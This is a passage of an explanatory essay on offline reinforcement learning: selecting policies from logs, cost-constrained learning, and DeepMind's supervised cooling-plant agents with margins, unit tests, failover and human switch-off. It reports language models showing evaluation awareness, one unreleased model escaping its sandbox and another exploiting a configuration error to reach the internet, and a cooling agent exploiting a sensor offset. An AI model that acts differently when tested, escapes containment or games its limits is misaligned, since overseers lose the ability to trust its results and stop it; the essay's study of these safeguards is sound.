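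One practical response is to discard policies that match the logged data poorly before ranking the rest. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a paper on hospital ventilators, keeps the 10% of each algorithm's saved policies that best match the patient records, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. This guards against overestimating a policy's value, but it may also discard the policies that would improve most on current practice.

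### Adding a few live trials

If logs cannot settle the choice, a small number of real trials may. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, a paper that Paduraru co-authored, start from the estimates of fitted Q evaluation and then decide which policy to try next. Their method assumes that policies that take similar actions in the logged states have similar values, so a trial of one policy also improves the estimates for its neighbours. It scores policy $k$ as

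$$u_k = m_k + \sqrt{\beta\, v_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the current estimate of its value, $v_k$ the uncertainty about that estimate, expressed as a variance, and $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. The policy with the highest score runs next.

On four simulated robot-arm tasks, the active method cut regret by more than half compared with fitted Q evaluation alone, using fewer than 100 trials. On a real robotic arm that stacks objects, fitted Q evaluation alone already ranked the policies very well, which partly answers the worry that Paine's results came only from simulation. The active method still achieved lower regret there after fewer than 200 trials.

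The formula rewards uncertainty, so the method deliberately tries policies that nobody knows much about. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that the hardware enforces the safety limits. If a policy became dangerous, a safety controller would stop it early, and the resulting low reward would make the method less likely to try it again. This is reasonable for a robotic arm with a reliable cut-off, but on a cooling plant every stop would mean another costly takeover by the fallback controller. The team also suggests searching only among safe policies but did not test this. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the problem by dividing a limited number of live interactions between evaluating policies and improving them.

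An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a different test, because its policy will change. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the example of a water treatment plant. They build a rough simulator from the plant's logs, let agents with different hyperparameters learn in it, and pick the settings that work best. They also have to choose what the simulator predicts for actions missing from the logs. Predicting bad outcomes favours settings that avoid those actions, while predicting good outcomes favours settings that explore them. Zhao and colleagues consider both choices defensible, but the pessimistic one seems the better default for a plant where a bad trial could damage equipment.

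### Learning from logs under a cost limit

None of these rankings treats safety separately from reward. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, do so by solving a constrained Markov decision process from logs alone. Their method learns a weight $w(s,a)$ for each logged state and action, which says how much more often the new policy would reach that combination than the logs do. The estimated cost is then

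$$\hat{J}_c = \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\left[w(s,a)\, c(s,a)\right]$$

If water overheats in 2 per cent of the logged steps, each overheated step has a cost of 1, and the new policy would reach such steps three times as often, its estimated average cost is 0.06 per step. A penalty discourages large departures from the logged behaviour.

Errors in the cost estimate matter more than errors in the reward estimate. An agent can often improve with inaccurate rewards as long as better actions still score higher than worse ones. But the cost has to stay within a fixed limit, so its actual value matters. If the limit is 0.1, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.09 meets it on paper but breaks it if the true cost is 0.11. The team therefore applies the limit to an upper bound on the cost. The method finds the reweighting of the logs, within a chosen distance of the original, that gives the highest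 cost, and keeps that cost under the limit. A larger distance makes the policy more cautious.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, staying close to the logs improved safety. When its cost was 0.11, every other method broke the limit badly, while COptiDICE generally met it but lost some reward when data was scarce. On simulated control tasks with mostly safe logs, the version of COptiDICE without the upper bound still often broke the limit. Staying close to the logged behaviour makes a policy easier to evaluate, but it can also preserve the old controller's violations.

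### Rare failures and recognised tests

Ranking policies by average reward can favour a dangerous one, even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose one policy saves 10 units of energy every day. Another saves 12, but one day in a thousand it damages equipment worth 1,000 units. The second policy ranks first because its average gain is 11. A 100-day live test might not reveal the problem either, since the policy has about a 90 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. COptiDICE's limit also applies to an average. The ventilator study uses a version of fitted Q evaluation that estimates the whole distribution of returns, which can help expose a rare loss, but only if the logs contain evidence of it.

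More test days would eventually reveal the cooling policy's failure rate. Extra testing may be less informative for current language models, because they can show signs of recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports, among the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such signs make good results harder to interpret, though they do not prove that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

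A cooling policy receives temperatures, flow rates and similar readings. It has no concept of a test, so it can't deliberately behave differently during one. It may still do worse in service than in testing, but the cause would be something like a worn pump or an unusually hot week, which engineers can look for in the plant's measurements.

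## Learning control of two working cooling plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that DeepMind and Google ran on two working cooling plants with Trane Technologies, a company that supplies building management systems. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent had to learn from old logs and from its own live decisions.

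In plants like these, water carries heat out of the building. Chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release it into the air. In cold weather, some plants can also cool the water with the chillers' compressors off. Trane's existing controller ran the plants by fixed rules for decisions such as when to start another chiller. It had produced the old logs, so it was the behaviour policy, and it was also the fallback controller whenever the agent was off.

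### Twelve settings and 83 limits

Every five minutes the agent received 50 measurements and proposed values for 12 settings. At one site, seven of the settings were target temperatures, a flow rate and a water pressure. The other five were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run, with separate counts for the two cooling modes and the two water loops. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

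The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. An action limit might cap a chiller's target temperature. The agent can check this before sending a setting, so the team could guarantee that it never proposed a forbidden one. A limit on readings might require the water to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) for the next 15 minutes. Nobody can guarantee that in advance, because it depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

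Small violations of the reading limits were tolerable, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to say how heavily to penalize a given violation. This ruled out a simple penalty in the reward. Luo and colleagues instead designed the agent to meet the 24 limits whenever its model predicted the readings correctly, and made manual adjustments when that wasn't enough.

### How the agent chose an action

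The model consisted of ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. Given the current measurements and a possible action, each network predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each reading with a limit would reach. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

The networks learned from what happened after each logged action. Luo and colleagues avoided off-policy training, which fitted Q evaluation uses, partly because it is known to go wrong on logged data and partly because facility managers found a fixed 15-minute window easier to understand than a discount factor.

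Each decision then took four steps:

1. Generate up to about 100,000 candidate actions that meet all the action limits, most of them close to the previous settings.
2. Predict the energy use and the limited readings for each candidate. The average of the ten predictions is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree.
3. Discard every candidate whose predicted reading, plus one standard deviation, breaks a limit. For a lower limit, the margin goes the other way.
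4. In 95 per cent of decisions, choose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy plus one standard deviation. In the other 5 per cent, choose at random, but favour candidates with low predicted energy minus one standard deviation.

If $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and standard deviation of the energy predictions, the two rules in the last step are

$$\text{cautious: } \min_a\, \left(\mu_E + \sigma_E\right) \qquad \text{exploring: } P(a) \propto e^{-\beta\left(\mu_E - \sigma_E\right)}$$

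where $\beta$ controls how strongly the random choice favours promising actions. The following made-up example has three candidates and a limit of 45°F:

| Action | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted energy | Cautious score | Exploring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.4 | 45.2, rejected | | | |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 310 ± 5 | 315 | 305 |
| C | 43.5 ± 0.3 | 43.8 | 305 ± 20 | 325 | 285 |

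The agent rejects A although its best estimate is within the limit. The cautious rule picks B because the networks' predictions of its energy use are similar. The exploring rule favours C, which might use much less energy, and trying it would show whether it does.

The agent explored in about 14 of its 288 daily decisions, choosing only among actions that had passed the safety check. This was much more careful than the purely random exploration that Amodei and colleagues had criticised. The agent also avoided two weaknesses of the safety layer, because it looked three steps ahead instead of one and could handle many limits at once.

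A 15-minute prediction was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the machines, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one the agent would have had to know whether the others could cope for that long. The team instead wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data, so the agent never had to learn by trial what happens when a chiller shuts down at the wrong time. The team also let the existing system decide the order in which the chillers took turns, because the effects of that order appear over weeks.

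### A model that ignored its own actions

The safety margin depends on the networks' predictions differing where they are uncertain. But ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. An early version of the model predicted the plant's behaviour accurately while ignoring the actions altogether, a fault the margin could easily have missed.

The old logs caused this. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed, and a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling alone. The model therefore scored well on ordinary accuracy tests on the logs, but it could not predict the differences in effect between the 100,000 actions an agent has to compare.

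To detect the problem, the team borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small piece of a program at a time. Each test took a real moment from the data, changed a single action and compared the model's response with the expected one. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. Experts in heating and cooling supplied the expected responses and checked them against the historical data. The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and a large set of automatically generated tests.

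The team combined them into one score, the average error in the predicted change:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{\lvert \Delta_{\text{predicted}} - \Delta_{\text{expected}} \rvert}{\text{typical size of the change}}$$

Suppose switching from two chillers to one would save 40 kilowatts. A model that ignores actions predicts no change, so it is off by 40 kilowatts even if it forecasts total consumption well. A score measuring this kind of error became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

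To fix the problems the unit tests had revealed, the team first limited the inputs for each group of predictions to the actions that directly affected it and a few relevant measurements. Overall, they kept only 50 of the 176 available measurements. The restricted model did much better on the unit tests. Its ordinary prediction error sometimes rose, but Luo and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a model that captured cause and effect.

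Even then, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from the agent's own decisions, which was more useful because it contained more varied actions, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. The old controller's logs were the safest to collect but a poor basis for predicting which actions were safe, and getting better data had required the agent to explore on a live plant.

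Three months of control on alternate days produces only about 13,000 decisions. Even an agent in control every day would need more than nine years to record as many steps as *CAPSULE* used for pre-training.

The unit tests are also limited because they cover only relationships that experts already know, and each test changes one action while everything else stays fixed. A model could pass them all and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings.

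### Limits that conflicted

The facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong when they looked at a situation. Listing every possible problem in advance, in a form a program could use, was much harder, and they had never had to do it before. Some of the results were complicated; one temperature limit was a nested formula involving six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the managers and subject to change.

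The first list of limits contained mistakes, which the team discovered in two ways. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and ruled out every action, so the agent produced none. At other times, engineers comparing the agent with Trane's controller noticed the controller taking actions that the agent would also have taken if its limits had allowed them. In both cases the team worked with Trane to find the limits responsible and correct or relax them.

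Relaxing a limit that the old controller regularly broke seems reasonable, since the building had evidently tolerated this. But both kinds of discovery reveal only limits that are too strict. A missing limit blocks nothing, so people would discover it only if they noticed the agent doing something odd or if equipment was damaged. Close monitoring by people who knew the plants was the main protection against missing limits.

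A limit can also apply to the wrong measurement. At one point a chiller's internal sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement over the old controller, which it is if the chiller's sensor was at fault. If the main sensor had been reading too low, the agent would have sent 47°F water into the building without breaking any limit it had been given.

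### Switching the agent off

Trane's controller ran the plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Even with the switch on, the building management system applied its own safety checks and could alter an action before it reached the equipment.

Control automatically went back to Trane's controller if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also shut the agent off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shut-off, Trane had to switch the agent back on.

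Trane's controller resembles the trusted policy in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, except that the controller took over for a violation only after a reading had passed its limit. That is acceptable where temperatures drift slowly and a brief excess does little damage. People could also stop the agent but didn't have to approve each action, so nobody had to be on hand every five minutes.

### Three months at each site

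To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the agent and Trane's controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's choices would not affect the other's results. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand.

The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This was a demanding comparison because engineers had tuned Trane's controller while preparing the buildings for the experiment. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers used more power, but they gave the chillers colder water, which reduced total energy use. The agent adjusted the target temperature for this water, which Trane's controller kept fixed.

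The agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Both sometimes broke the limits, in part because some were too tight. This is good evidence that a learning agent can run a real plant about as safely as the rules it replaces, at least under close supervision, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with a rare emergency. The trials took place in the milder months between seasons, whereas a mistake would matter most when the weather is hot and demand is high. The savings were also smaller in those conditions, because the equipment then runs near its maximum and leaves the agent fewer choices.

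There are sensible reasons for safeguards such as the safety margin, the unit tests and the handwritten rules for the chillers, but nobody has measured what any of them contributed. Researchers usually measure this by ablation, removing one component at a time and comparing the results. Each version would have had to run long enough to cover a range of weather, while filters clogged, sensors drifted and engineers changed the software that carried out the agent's commands. Luo and colleagues considered this infeasible in the time they had, so they ran no ablations. The agent's savings at one site grew over time, but the team could not separate the effect of more data from that of software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

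### From recommendations to direct control

The basic method came from Google's data centres. Evans and Gao (2016) describe it in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Groups of neural networks predicted a data centre's energy efficiency, and two further groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that recommended actions would not break any operating limits. In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent.

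At first, operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out themselves. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that they told the company this took too much effort, and that by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. The company confined the agent to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Savings averaged around 30 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 9 and 13 per cent at the commercial plants, because the buildings and the existing controllers were different.

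The 2018 system already had many of the later safeguards. The agent rejected actions it had low confidence in, and the local control system checked the agent's instructions against a separate list of limits. DeepMind (2018) also lists automatic failover after a violation, a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes, and a human override that takes priority over the agent. Neither post names Paduraru. Luo and colleagues credit the 2018 system to Chris Gamble and Jim Gao. They describe their own algorithm as similar, with additions to handle several chillers, many more limits, and demand that changes with the number of people in a building.

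The two posts outline a staged rollout in which people first carried out the agent's advice, then the agent acted within a narrow range, with a wider one to follow. They give no test that the system had to pass before each step. The documentation for the commercial plants covers less. It describes the operator's switch, the alternating days and the option of returning to the old controller, but no planned sequence in which the agent earned more freedom. The team relaxed some limits during the project to correct the list, not to reward good performance.

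There is little evidence of later use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) states that the system runs across Google's worldwide data centres, but gives only the 2016 savings figures. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, also treats Google's control of chillers and pumps at five-minute intervals as an existing practice. It asks who stays in charge, and warns that more complex control systems can fail in more complex ways, for instance when a sensor is faulty. Neither source reports on the two commercial plants after the trials. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still describes reinforcement learning methods as brittle and dependent on accurate simulators.

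Part of the reason may be that each plant needed months of work on data, limits and tests. A checklist from the first site made the data checks at the second much quicker, but Luo and colleagues say that wide use would require less engineering for each new building.

### Halting a general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose AI now use some of the same precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by OpenAI staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

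OpenAI has had to stop its models more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should now be a condition for continuing such training, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

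The cooling agent was much easier to stop safely than a general-purpose agent would be. It could change only 12 settings, each within a fixed range, and most of the harm it could do would have been limited to the buildings and their equipment. When someone switched it off, a controller with a long record on the same plant took over, and the main consequence was a higher electricity bill. A general-purpose agent may be halfway through a task on other people's computers when it is told to stop. Stopping it does not undo what it has already done, and there may be no older system that can safely take over.
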